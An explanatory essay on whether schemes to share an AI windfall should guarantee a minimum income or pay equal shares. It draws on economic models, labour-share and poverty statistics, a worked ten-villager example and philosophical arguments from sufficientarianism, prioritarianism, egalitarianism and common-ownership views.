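# Guaranteed floors and equal shares in schemes to distribute wealth from AI

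## The two designs and the problem they address

Artificial intelligence (AI) may bring a few firms and their owners very large profits or asset gains, referred to here as an AI windfall. Most plans for sharing this windfall with everyone else use one of two designs or combine them. A floor guarantees every member of the scheme a minimum level of income or services. An equal share pays every member the same amount, which depends on how much there is to distribute. Both give something to people who own little, so they are easy to confuse, but their effects differ when the windfall is larger or smaller than expected, and when many people lose their wages at once.

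Both ideas are older than AI. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, cite Thomas Paine's 1797 proposal to give Americans a lump sum on reaching adulthood, as compensation for the unequal distribution of land and wealth. That is close to an equal share. President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan was closer to a guaranteed floor, and it failed over worries that it was poorly targeted.

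### Why AI might concentrate income

Everyone has one brain and has to do their own work in person, so the capacity to earn a wage is spread fairly widely, despite differences in skill. Owners of capital, however, can accumulate it without limit and leave it to their children. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) base their argument in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* on this difference. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), and they cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They expect the ownership of AI to be even more concentrated, because frontier models are so expensive to train and a firm can copy a finished model onto all the hardware it can get.

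If that is right, a shift of income from wages to capital raises inequality even when nobody's holdings change. When wages make up 60% of national income, someone who earns the average wage but owns a tenth of the average amount of capital receives 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.1), or 64% of the average income. The figure falls to 28% when wages make up 20%, and to 10% when there are no wages at all. This need not mean poverty, because if average income had meanwhile grown tenfold, 10% of the new average would equal the old average. The person would be richer than before but much further behind large owners of capital, and would receive nothing from a floor fixed at the old average but would still receive an equal share.

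How far wages would fall depends on what machines can do without people. Growiec and colleagues write total output as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)). Here K is physical capital, including computing hardware and robots, H is human cognitive work, and G combines human and machine thinking into the instructions that physical capital needs in order to produce anything. They then work through three cases:

- AI remains a tool. People are the scarce ingredient, extra AI adds less and less, and wages keep a stable share of income in the long run.
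- AI fully automates some essential tasks. Workers move to the tasks that remain, and spending follows them there because those tasks are now the bottleneck. Inequality may rise for a good while, but wages again settle at a stable share.
- AI can perform every essential task. The share going to human work then tends to zero and the share going to physical capital tends to one.

Under full automation, the share of income going to AI software also tends to zero. Software can spread to any hardware that exists, so hardware becomes the scarce resource. AI developers might take a rapidly growing share of income for a time, but the lasting gains would go to the owners of computers and robots.

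Korinek and Juelfs add that the wage for a job cannot exceed the cost of having a machine do it. If that cost falls below what a person needs to live on, people with no assets or other income cannot survive, however much they work. By their figures, 47% of American families had no exposure to the stock market in 2019, and the median family's net worth covered about two years of income.

The argument assumes that ownership stays as unequal as it is now, that workers and owners receive roughly what they contribute to output, and (for policy purposes) that people remain in control of AI. It includes no dates or magnitudes. The wage share falls towards zero only under full automation, in which unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people.

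Competition might also spread the gains. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech covered in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) that AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" if companies keep competing, or could enrich the owners of a few winners. "No one knows the degree to which the benefits will be shared," he said. Such competition would reduce profits on AI models but would do less to reduce the returns on chips and robots, where Growiec and colleagues expect the income to end up.

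### The evidence so far

American workers are receiving a smaller share of what businesses produce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share, the percentage of output paid to workers as compensation, at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the preceding year, profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7%, while hourly pay at nonfarm businesses rose 0.7% after inflation.

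Most of the fall in the US labour share came before generative AI, though an AI windfall might look similar in the statistics. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Economists disagree about whether some of the decline is an artefact of how businesses record their income (*American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, International Business Times, 2026).

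The productivity data are no clearer. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures vary widely. Growth over the year was 2.4%. Growth has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost exactly the average since 1947. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that economists still expect spending on AI to produce large gains.

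The best evidence of harm to workers concerns the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among experienced workers held steady. In the August 2026 update, the gap is 19%, up from 15% a year earlier on the same measure, according to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. The figure compares young people in exposed and less exposed occupations against past trends, so it is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs to AI. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was widespread. They also found no displacement across the economy.

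*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, similarly found that new graduates in the most exposed subjects had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. Both results can be true, because a graduate who takes worse-paid work in another field is not unemployed.

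The case for a sharing scheme therefore depends mostly on a forecast. Anyone designing a scheme now does not know how large the windfall will be, or whether there will be one.

### A village of ten people

Suppose ten villagers have yearly incomes of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30, 45 and 60 coins, 200 in all, and the village receives a fund of 20 coins.

Under a floor of 10 coins, the village pays each person only what they need to reach 10. The four poorest need 8, 6, 4 and 2 coins, which uses up the fund. Under an equal share, everyone receives 2 coins.

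| Income before | With a floor of 10 | With an equal share of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 15 | 15 | 17 |
| 20 | 20 | 22 |
| 30 | 30 | 32 |
| 45 | 45 | 47 |
| 60 | 60 | 62 |

The equal share leaves three people below 10 coins, and it gives the richest villager as much as the poorest. The villager on 10 coins gains from the equal share but gets nothing from the floor, which raises four poorer people to 10 coins as well.

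If the fund doubles to 40, the equal share doubles to 4. The floor still costs 20, so half the fund sits unspent unless the village raises its guarantee (40 coins would pay for a floor of 14). If the fund instead halves from 20 to 10, the equal share drops to 1 without breaking any promise. To keep the floor at 10, however, the village must find another 10 coins elsewhere. Otherwise it must lower the guarantee to a little over 7.

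If the villager on 15 coins loses their job and falls to zero, the floor costs 30 coins instead of 20, while the cost of the equal share stays the same. This matters a good deal for AI because the technology that fills the fund could also take away the villagers' incomes. The cost of a floor could then grow faster than the fund, whereas an equal share leaves the risk with the villager who lost the job and now has 2 coins to live on.

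### Source, division and form

The village example doesn't specify where the 20 coins came from, and their source changes the result even though the equal share paid out is the same. If they came from outside, say from a mineral find, the gap between richest and poorest stays at 58 coins. Growiec and colleagues likewise note that a universal payment, taken by itself, leaves the variance of incomes unchanged because it adds the same sum to every income. If the village instead raises the 20 coins with a 10% tax on all incomes, the richest ends with 56 and the poorest with 3.8, and the gap narrows to 52.2. If the villager with 60 coins pays the whole 20, that person ends with 42, the villager who began with 45 becomes the richest with 47, and the gap narrows to 43.

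The funding source also affects how long a scheme can last. Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on the use of AI models (a "token tax") to become less effective as AI software's share of income shrinks, whereas a tax on capital would fall on a growing share of income. But capital can move abroad, so they think taxing it would often require international cooperation.

How to divide the money is a separate decision, and it distinguishes a floor from an equal share. Another decision is what people receive. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, set aside how a state would raise the revenue and sort proposals by how much control over capital they would give citizens. Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of income or work. Under universal basic services, the state provides necessities such as housing and food for free. Universal basic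 capital spreads ownership of productive assets broadly, so that everyone receives capital income. A scheme could also hand out computing power.

People who receive cash can spend it as they choose, including on shares. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why a state might hand out ownership anyway: people may save too little of their cash, concentrated control of capital may give the wealthiest undue political influence, and a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. Ownership also grows automatically with the capital stock, whereas a cash payment needs a rule to raise it. Growiec and colleagues add the condition that recipients must not be able to sell or accumulate their holdings, because ownership would otherwise concentrate again.

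### One payment, two aims

A universal payment, which gives everyone the same amount, can either guarantee a floor or divide a fund into equal shares. For example, a village of ten people might have a fund of 20 coins and a poorest villager with only 2. To guarantee everyone at least 10 coins through a universal payment, the village would have to pay each person 8, which costs 80 coins, four times the fund. Need sets the size of this payment, and the village has to find the money. If the village instead divides its 20 coins equally, the available funds set the size of the payment. Each person gets 2 coins, and the poorest villager lives on 4.

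Writers on basic income often mix these two designs. Korinek and Juelfs define a universal basic income as a transfer that lets recipients meet their basic needs, which is a floor. But they recommend a modest initial payment that grows in line with non-labour national income, which is the rule for an equal share. They would start small because $1,000 a month for every American would have used up almost all federal revenue in 2022, and income-tested payments, which shrink as the recipient's other income rises, did more for those in need. They argue that targeting the poor would bring much less benefit once most people need support. Under their plan, the payment would start out too small to live on and might eventually cover basic needs several times over, but its growth would not depend on what those needs cost.

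The distinction matters less when there is enough money. Once the village fund reaches 80 coins, dividing it equally brings everyone to at least 10, so a guaranteed floor of 10 adds nothing.

### The kinds of scheme

Some proposals rely on company pledges. Under the best-known, the Windfall Clause, a firm commits to give away part of its profits if they become enormous relative to gross world product, the total yearly economic output of all countries. Such a pledge specifies where the money comes from but may not specify how it is divided.

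Others would use a sovereign wealth fund to hold shares in AI companies. These are state-owned investment funds, which countries often build from resource revenue. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in 2021 that large corporations give equity to a public fund that would pay every citizen each year. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and a more recent proposal from OpenAI also involve national funds.

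A compute dividend would give each person a share of computing power or AI use, either instead of money or alongside it. Growiec and colleagues discuss a different plan, in which the state would auction permits to build computing hardware and robots and distribute the proceeds to people as money. The hardware would stay with its owners.

Most practical experience with such schemes comes from oil funds. Alaska's fund pays eligible residents an equal yearly cash sum, called the Permanent Fund dividend. Norway's fund helps finance a welfare state, an arrangement Trammell and Ho consider closer to universal basic services.

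## The moral arguments for a floor and for equal shares

Someone can prefer either Norway's arrangement or Alaska's for purely practical reasons, but the choice also depends on whether inequality still matters once everybody has enough. Philosophers disagree about that. Others think need is irrelevant because they believe the money already belongs to everyone.

### Having enough

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known defence of a floor in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). He argued that it matters morally whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter morally whether some had more than others. This view is called sufficientarianism.

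In one of Frankfurt's examples, ten people each need five units of a scarce resource, such as medicine, to survive, and there are only forty units. If everyone gets an equal share of four units, all ten die, whereas giving five units each to eight people keeps those eight alive. The example depends on four units being useless, but a small sum of money seldom is. In the village of ten described earlier, an equal share of 2 coins left three people below the line but still did them some good. The example therefore shows that equal division can be disastrous, but not that it usually is.

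Frankfurt also disputed a standard economic argument for equality, which holds that equal incomes would produce the most benefit overall because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. He argued that an extra dollar doesn't always bring less benefit than the one before. The dollar that completes a long-planned purchase, for example, may be worth more to the buyer than any of the earlier ones.

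On Frankfurt's account, people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be. That amount could be far more than they need to survive. He accepted that inequality can do harm through its effects, for example on political influence. But he denied that economic inequality is objectionable in itself, and he still held this view in *On Inequality* (2015), as Rondel (2016) explains in *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*.

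Paula Casal separated two claims in this position in "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007). The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to reach some threshold. The negative thesis is that further distributive requirements, such as equality, do not apply once they have. The positive thesis is enough to justify a floor, and Casal notes in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (2024) that few authors reject it entirely. The negative thesis is necessary only for arguing that nobody has a claim of justice to the rest of an AI windfall once it has paid for the floor.

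### Equality, priority and levelling down

Egalitarianism is the view that inequality is itself a concern, even when everyone has enough. Its defenders usually argue that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised the Levelling Down Objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, illustrates it with two outcomes. Everybody has a welfare level of 9 in the first, while half the people are at 99 and half at 100 in the second. If inequality is bad in itself, the first outcome must be better in one respect, although everyone in it is far worse off. Egalitarians can answer that they care about welfare too and would choose the second outcome overall. Crisp thinks that seeing any reason at all to choose the first counts heavily against their view.

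The levelling-down objection applies to destroying an AI windfall but not to handing it out, because then somebody gains. Parfit also pointed out that many egalitarians object to how an inequality came about, for instance through unjust treatment, and they need not see anything good in equal misery.

Crisp also argues, more speculatively, that the idea of fairness behind egalitarianism may have grown out of envy. He calls this a "mere hypothesis", and it is the weaker part of his case. John Rawls, whom he cites, had already answered a similar suggestion from Freud by pointing out that children's resentment might equally come from a sense that someone has treated them unfairly.

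Parfit's alternative is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian likewise cares about how badly off people are in absolute terms and does not care about the gap between them and others for its own sake.

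In the village, this comes very close to a floor. Suppose a coin does equal good to anyone at a given income, and a prioritarian has 20 coins to hand out. The first 2 go to the villager on 2 coins, who then has as much as the villager on 4. The next 4 lift both of them to 6, another 6 lift three people to 8, and the last 8 lift four people to 10, exactly as a floor of 10 would. With 40 coins, a sufficientarian who thinks 10 is enough stops after handing out 20, while the prioritarian continues until five people have 14.

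Neither of them would pay everyone the same amount, and neither would an egalitarian who wanted to narrow the gaps, because equal payments don't produce equal outcomes. As long as money is short and the village knows who is poor, all three theories favour paying the poorest first, so the moral case for equal payments needs a different argument.

### Crisp's threshold

Crisp agrees with Parfit that the badly off deserve priority but thinks this priority ends once people are well enough off. He reaches this conclusion by testing several versions of the priority view.

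It seems better to count the size of each benefit and the number of people who receive it, with more weight for benefits to people who are worse off, than always to put the worst-off person first. Always putting that person first would mean that giving a chocolate to one person in serious pain takes priority over relieving the almost equally serious pain of 1,000 others. Crisp tries a weighted scale on which rising from level 1 to level 2 scores 100, the next step 99, and so on down to 1. Lifting ten people from level 1 to level 51 scores 37,750. Giving a very good chocolate to each of 15,000 people at level 98 scores only 3 per person but 45,000 in total, so it ranks higher.

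One could give less weight to the number of people who benefit when those people are well off. Crisp objects with what he calls the Beverly Hills case, a choice between giving fine wine to 10 rich people at level 80 and giving it to 10,000 super-rich people at level 90. If the numbers are discounted heavily enough, the 10 come first because they are worse off, which he finds absurd. He sees no reason to favour the merely rich even if the two groups were the same size. A prioritarian might reply that the priority still exists at that level but is too slight to notice, and the example can't rule this out.

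Crisp proposes giving priority to worse-off people only below a threshold, which he bases on compassion. He imagines an impartial spectator, an idea he takes from Adam Smith, who puts himself in everyone's place and is more concerned for people the worse off they are. This special concern ends when a person has enough. Below the threshold, Crisp weighs how badly off people are, how many of them there are and how much they stand to gain. Any non-trivial benefit to them takes absolute priority over benefits to people above the threshold, and nobody above it has priority over anyone else above it.

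Giving absolute priority to people below a threshold can mean forgoing much larger gains for people above it. If the threshold is 25, raising one person from 22 to 24 counts as better than raising a whole group from 26 to 100. Crisp accepts this because he thinks there is something special about helping a person who is still badly off.

Crisp sets the threshold for having enough high. He thinks meeting people's needs isn't sufficient, because a spectator would still feel for a poor group who had all their needs met but lived among the very wealthy. His own intuition is that about eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone. A poverty line falls far short of that. Neither Crisp nor Frankfurt therefore supports the claim that inequality above a modest guaranteed income doesn't matter.

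### What happens above the line

Suppose the village has paid for its floor of 10 coins and now needs 5 more to mend a bridge. It could take them from the villager who has 15 or from the villager who has 60. Either way everyone still has at least 10, so someone who thinks 10 is enough and accepts the negative thesis cannot say that one tax is fairer than the other. Most people would say it is obviously fairer to tax the villager who has 60.

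This indifference is the main weakness that Casal and other critics found in the negative thesis. Raising the threshold makes the indifference easier to accept, but people who are already comfortable then count as lacking enough, and their claims hardly seem urgent. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, reports that Casal concluded sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but not replace them. Casal has since defended a role for sufficiency between generations, where equality is harder to apply. She still thinks that sufficiency views that include the negative thesis face decisive objections within a single generation.

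Robert Huseby kept both theses. In a 2010 paper he set two thresholds, a lower one at basic needs and a higher one at a reasonable chance of being content with one's life. Helping people is urgent mainly below the lower threshold, and inequality stops mattering only above the higher one. In *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, Huseby (2017) says that the lower the threshold, the more controversial the negative thesis becomes. The two-threshold version handles the bridge example well enough, since a villager with 15 coins may be far from content. But a government would then have to decide how much money gives people a reasonable chance of contentment, which is much harder than pricing food and rent.

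In *Reply to Critics*, Shields (2017) instead replaces the negative thesis with a "shift thesis", which holds that our reasons for helping people change once they have enough but do not disappear. He illustrates this with two reasons for giving someone more of a good. One always has a weight of 5, while the other starts out heavier and fades as the person acquires more. The fading reason is the stronger of the two until its weight drops below 5, after which the constant one is stronger. The point where their weights are equal is a threshold, and people above it still have a claim to more.

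Shields leaves open what should govern distribution above the threshold. Pierre-Etienne Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, calls this agnosticism rather than indifference, and Shields accepts the description. Shields says a principle of sufficiency can only be part of a theory of justice. Lasse Nielsen objects that other considerations could then outweigh getting everyone to the threshold. Shields agrees and thinks they sometimes should, because otherwise a tiny gain for someone below the threshold would always take priority over a huge gain for someone above it. Huseby complains that Shields never makes clear where the threshold lies, at least for personal autonomy, the good to which Shields applies the idea in most detail.

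Shields's position is compatible with using an AI windfall to pay for a floor first and then dividing whatever remains into equal shares, but also with several other uses of the remainder. Under the negative thesis, by contrast, no one can object on grounds of justice if the firms that earned the remainder keep it, provided the floor is high enough.

### Standing and power

In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson focused more on how people relate to one another than on how much they have. She argued that egalitarians should oppose relationships in which some people dominate, exploit or look down on others, and stop trying to compensate everyone for bad luck. In her view, people need lasting access to whatever allows them to live as human beings, take part in the economy and act as citizens of a democracy.

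That is a kind of floor, and Anderson found income differences above it less troubling in themselves. But she added that the acceptable amount of inequality depends partly on how easily the rich can turn money into status or influence over elections, so her floor can't be a fixed sum. Ten coins might be enough to stand as an equal in a village where the richest person has 60, but far too little if the richest person has 6,000, owns the mill and the newspaper, and has lent the mayor money.

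Frankfurt could accept most of this, since he allowed that inequality may have bad effects. If great wealth buys political control, a sufficientarian has reason to object even when everyone has enough, because the people in control could lower the floor. The disagreement is then largely about facts, especially whether laws can stop wealth from buying political control.

Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, think that by the time a scheme to redistribute AI profits comes into force, the people who control the AI economy may be strong enough to avoid paying. This could happen, they argue, because firms that no longer need many workers have less reason to compromise with them, and a state that gives its citizens benefits instead of relying on their taxes has less reason to listen to them.

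They mention the Medici and the robber barons as precedents. But an earlier essay by Huang and Manning, *Predistribution over Redistribution*, also includes cases in which governments subdued very rich firms. The United States broke up the Bell telephone company, whose revenue had peaked at under 2% of American GDP, and the British Crown took over the East India Company, which had private armies. Those governments still depended on human workers and soldiers, though, and Huang and Manning fear the loss of that dependence. The danger is plausible, but these precedents don't show how large it is.

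It isn't obvious that equal payments would help. They don't narrow the gap between rich and poor by themselves, and a cash dividend doesn't change who owns AI companies unless the scheme raises the money by taking shares from the owners. Fear of political control is a better argument for changing who owns things, or for strict limits on money in politics, than for equal payments.

One could also cap wealth directly. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that people who believe in a floor have good reasons to accept an upper limit too. Such a limit doesn't require equal incomes between the floor and the cap.

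Huang and Manning prefer to spread ownership, and they take their moral argument from Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls rejected welfare-state capitalism, in which the government lets productive property concentrate and then tops up the incomes of people who end up with too little. A floor paid out of concentrated profits belongs to this system. He preferred a "property-owning democracy", an idea he took from the economist James Meade, in which capital and skills are widely held from the start. He thought this would "put all citizens in a position to manage their own affairs" and give them more equal political influence.

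Huang and Manning call this approach predistribution. It would include education, access to AI tools and universal basic capital. Their main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans. They credit it with helping to create the largest middle class in American history.

The precedent applies only in part. Training pays because employers want the skills, and if AI fully automated work, the extreme case that Growiec and colleagues model, new skills would earn very little. Huang and Manning answer that people who don't work could still own AI assets, so their plan would then have to rely on its ownership half. If people held shares in a fund but someone else voted on their behalf, they would receive income without much say over the companies. Huang and Manning also say that early action on a large universal basic income is politically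 difficult now, and the same may be true of shared ownership.

### Claims of ownership

Thomas Paine made a case for equal payments without relying on any general theory of equality. In "Agrarian Justice" (1797) he argued that the earth in its uncultivated state was the common property of the human race. A farmer who clears a field owns the improvement but did not make the land. Since nobody can separate the improvement from the land, the farmer holds both, and everyone else loses access to land they once shared. Paine concluded that landowners owe the community a rent.

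Paine proposed to tax estates at death and use the money to pay £15 to each person on turning 21 and £10 a year to each person from the age of 50. Rich and poor would receive the same, because the payment replaced a lost inheritance and was a right rather than charity. He also held that nobody born into civilisation should be worse off than they would have been before it began, which is a kind of floor.

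The political philosopher Hillel Steiner applied a similar principle to the whole world. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), he argued that everyone has an equal claim to the value of natural resources. Owners would pay the value of what nature supplied into a global fund and keep the value of their own improvements. Everyone would own an equal share of the fund. Similarly, the Windfall Trust would treat everyone as an equal beneficiary of AI wealth.

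Thomas Pogge also started from natural resources but argued for a floor. Under his Global Resources Dividend, governments would pay a small part of the value of any resources they use or sell, and the proceeds would go towards ending severe poverty. He estimated that about 1% of world product would be enough, which was roughly $300 billion a year when he first worked out the plan.

When two people jointly own a field, the richer one usually still gets their half of the rent, which makes Steiner's equal division look more natural than spending the money on the poor. A claim of common ownership explains why owners should pay, but it doesn't justify a floor without another premise. Pogge's is that the global economic order harms the poor, so richer countries owe them more than generosity.

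### Whether AI is a common inheritance

Paine's second argument fits AI better than his argument about land. He thought that people owe society part of whatever they accumulate beyond what their own hands produce, because they gain it through living in society. AI companies have trained their models on writing, code and images that millions of people made, and Sanders concludes from this in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public should share in the wealth.

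The strongest reply is that training a model takes nothing away from the public. A landowner who fences a field stops others from grazing sheep there, but after a company trains a model on an encyclopedia, everyone can still read the encyclopedia and other companies can train on it too. Paine's landowners owed compensation for a loss, and it is hard to say what the public has lost here. The argument may also be too broad. If drawing on common knowledge creates a debt, nearly everyone owes one, since novelists, surgeons and toolmakers all draw on what earlier people knew.

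Defenders of the claim can point to lost income instead. A translator may keep her old translations but lose her income to a system they helped train. This seems to me the best defense of the comparison with land, because her own work contributed to her loss.

But it supports compensating people in her position in proportion to what they lost, and gives no obvious reason to pay everyone the same amount.

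The moral claim to a share also depends on which asset earns the income. The world's writing went into AI software, but if Growiec and colleagues are right, the lasting income under full automation would come from hardware. Steiner's argument may then cover more of the money than the appeal to shared knowledge does, because data centres and robots need land, minerals and energy. It would still cover only the value of those natural inputs, not the whole windfall.

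Public funding of research supports a narrower claim. Huang and Manning point out that American government agencies, including the National Science Foundation, paid for much of the foundational research, and they suggest that companies could contribute shares according to how much they used it. A government that paid for research has a reasonable case for a return. But the return would depend on how much it contributed, and the claim would belong to that country's taxpayers, whereas the writing came from all over the world. The argument also doesn't favor a floor over equal shares, because the government could spend its return on either, or on something else such as roads.

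Capita's *The New Commons* (2025) distinguishes its argument from the one about public funding. It holds that the great gains will come when AI systems improve themselves in ways that people don't fully direct or understand, and that no one person or company can justifiably own the resulting wealth. It compares this wealth to the oil behind Alaska's dividend and concludes that people should receive it in cash. But the fact that nobody earned the wealth doesn't by itself show that everybody owns it. The owner of an orchard usually owns even the apples from trees that seeded themselves. If the owner did little to deserve a large crop, that is a good reason to tax it, but it doesn't give the neighbours equal shares in the orchard.

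The appeal to common inheritance is therefore better at rebutting the idea that AI firms deserve everything they earn than at proving what share a particular person is owed. It gives a government some justification for collecting the money. Justifying an equal division still requires Steiner's premise that all people have the same claim to what none of them made, and that premise is more convincing for land and minerals than for trained models.

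### When there is far more than enough

Suppose the village fund holds 2,000 coins, ten times the villagers' combined income. A floor of 10 still costs 20 coins, or 1% of the fund. The village could also afford a much more generous floor. Raising everybody to 60, which only the richest villager had before, would cost 400 coins, or a fifth of the fund.

But 1,600 coins remain. If they go to the villager who already had 60, that person ends up with 1,660, about three-quarters of all the income in the village, compared with 30% before. Equal shares would instead give each villager 200 coins, leaving the poorest with 202 and the richest with 260. The poorest villager ends up with less than a third as much under the generous floor as under equal shares.

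Sufficientarians, prioritarians and egalitarians could all agree to help the poorest first if there were only 20 coins to spend, but with 2,000 they disagree about most of the money. A sufficientarian who thinks 60 coins per person is enough has no objection in principle to the owner keeping the rest. A prioritarian still sees some value in raising people above 60, and an egalitarian objects to the gap between the owner and everyone else. Anderson would ask what power 1,660 coins could buy in a village of ten, where they would probably be enough to buy control of the council.

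Abundance also weakens the usual objection to equal shares, that they waste money on the rich while the poor go short, because nobody goes short at 200 coins each. And a villager who claims a share as a co-owner doesn't have to show need, so the claim still holds after a floor has made everyone comfortable.

How much this matters depends on whether "enough" stays the same as wealth grows. Crisp asks whether a spectator who knew of trillions of beings living far better than anyone on earth would set the threshold higher. He finds the question hard but keeps his threshold at eighty good years. That is easier to accept when extra wealth buys better wine. If it could buy a second eighty years, many people with only one lifetime would doubt that they had enough.

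## What the same money buys under each rule

If a national fund held $7 trillion, a figure from Senator Bernie Sanders's bill on AI companies, and paid out 5% of its value a year, the government would have $350 billion a year to distribute. The official poverty statistics cover 338.1 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026). An equal share would be about $1,035 per person, or $4,140 for a family of four.

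Of those people, 34.5 million (10.2%) were in poverty in 2025, so only about $36 billion of the $350 billion would go to people in poverty. The poverty line was roughly $16,330 for someone living alone and $32,970 for a family of four. The equal share of $1,035 would lift a single person over the line only if they already had at least $15,295. In 2024, 16.8 million Americans had incomes below half the poverty line, according to the poverty research centre at UC Davis. A single person in that group would still have less than $9,200 after receiving the share.

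How far the same money would go as a floor depends on the poverty gap, the total sum needed to lift everyone below the poverty line exactly up to it. No table published with *Poverty in the United States* (Bijou and Shrider, 2026), the Census Bureau's annual report, totals the gap, but a rough estimate is possible. If a third of poor people live alone and the rest live in families of four, their poverty lines average about $10,900 per person. Nearly half of them have incomes below half the line, so half the line, or $5,450, is a reasonable estimate of the typical shortfall. Multiplying that by 34.5 million poor people gives about $190 billion. Other plausible assumptions about family size and incomes could raise or lower this total by $40 billion.

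On that estimate, the fund could bring every American up to the poverty line and have $160 billion left, enough to give everyone an equal share of about $470. Under a pure floor, though, the 303.6 million people above the line would receive nothing.

The survey behind these figures misses some income. Respondents reported $1.34 trillion in Social Security benefits for 2025, but the government paid out about $1.44 trillion. The official measure also ignores tax credits and food assistance, so the real shortfall is probably smaller than the official one. But the $190 billion figure depends on the large assumption that nobody would earn less because of the floor.

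Equal shares also give larger households more relative to their needs. Four people living together need about twice as much as one person but receive four times the payment. Their combined payments equal 13% of the poverty line for a family of four, compared with 6% for someone living alone.

### Ways to deliver a floor

The cheapest way to guarantee a minimum income is a top-up. If the guarantee is $12,000 and someone earns $10,000, the government pays $2,000. If that person then earns another $1,000, the payment falls by $1,000 and they are no better off.

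The government can instead withdraw support gradually. With a guarantee G and a withdrawal rate t, a person who earns y receives G − ty. At a rate of 40%, the person earning $10,000 receives $8,000 and ends with $18,000. Payments stop when earnings reach G/t, which is $30,000 here. This costs more, because some people who earn more than the guarantee now receive payments too. In the earlier village of ten, topping everyone up to 10 coins cost 20 coins. A guarantee of 10 coins withdrawn at a rate of 50% would cost 37.5 coins and pay everyone who earns less than 20.

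Finally, the government can pay everyone G and collect an added tax t on what they earn. This sounds like a very different policy, but y + (G − ty) is the same as G + (1 − t)y, so the net incomes match:

| Earnings | Income-tested payment | Universal payment minus added tax | Net income either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 − $0 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 − $4,000 | $18,000 |
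| $20,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 − $8,000 | $24,000 |
| $30,000 | $0 | $12,000 − $12,000 | $30,000 |

The government pays these four people $24,000 under the income-tested version. Under the universal version, it pays them $48,000 and takes $24,000 back. The universal scheme looks twice as expensive in the budget, although its net cost is the same.

The match holds above $30,000 only if earnings above that level are exempt from the added tax. Someone earning $60,000 then pays $12,000 in added tax, receives $12,000 and still has $60,000. If the tax applies to all earnings, that person pays $24,000 and ends with $48,000, and the extra revenue helps finance everyone else's payment.

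Whether a universal payment wastes money on the rich therefore depends on the tax that comes with it. If $350 billion is shared equally with no added tax, most of it goes to people who aren't poor.

Officials running an income-tested scheme need to know what people earn now, and people who never apply get nothing. With a universal payment, the government can pay everyone first and adjust for income through the tax system later, so somebody who loses a job in March already has the money in April. However, the government must move much larger sums through the tax system.

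### The effect on inequality

Suppose the government taxes all income at a rate t and returns all the revenue in equal shares, and that the tax doesn't change what people earn. If the mean income is m, a person with income y ends with (1 − t)y + tm. The mean is still m, but the gap between any two people shrinks to (1 − t) times what it was. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between pairs of people divided by twice the mean, so it is also multiplied by (1 − t). A 10% tax would reduce the American Gini from 0.42 to 0.378, and a 50% tax would reduce it to 0.21, half its original value.

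Taxing only capital income usually narrows income gaps more for each dollar raised, because capital income is more concentrated than wages. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, a tax at rate t on one kind of income multiplies that income's own contribution to income variance by (1 − t)².

Sharing the $350 billion equally would reduce inequality only slightly. If mean income per person were $60,000, a proportional tax of about 1.7% would fund a payment of $1,035 each, and the Gini would fall from 0.42 to about 0.413. Funding the payment from outside the economy would lower the Gini by almost the same amount, because mean income would rise while the gaps between incomes stayed the same.

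A floor reduces the Gini coefficient more than equal shares do for the same money. In the village, the coefficient starts at 0.485. Handing out 20 coins from outside in equal shares lowers it to 0.441, while using them for a floor of 10 lowers it to 0.377.

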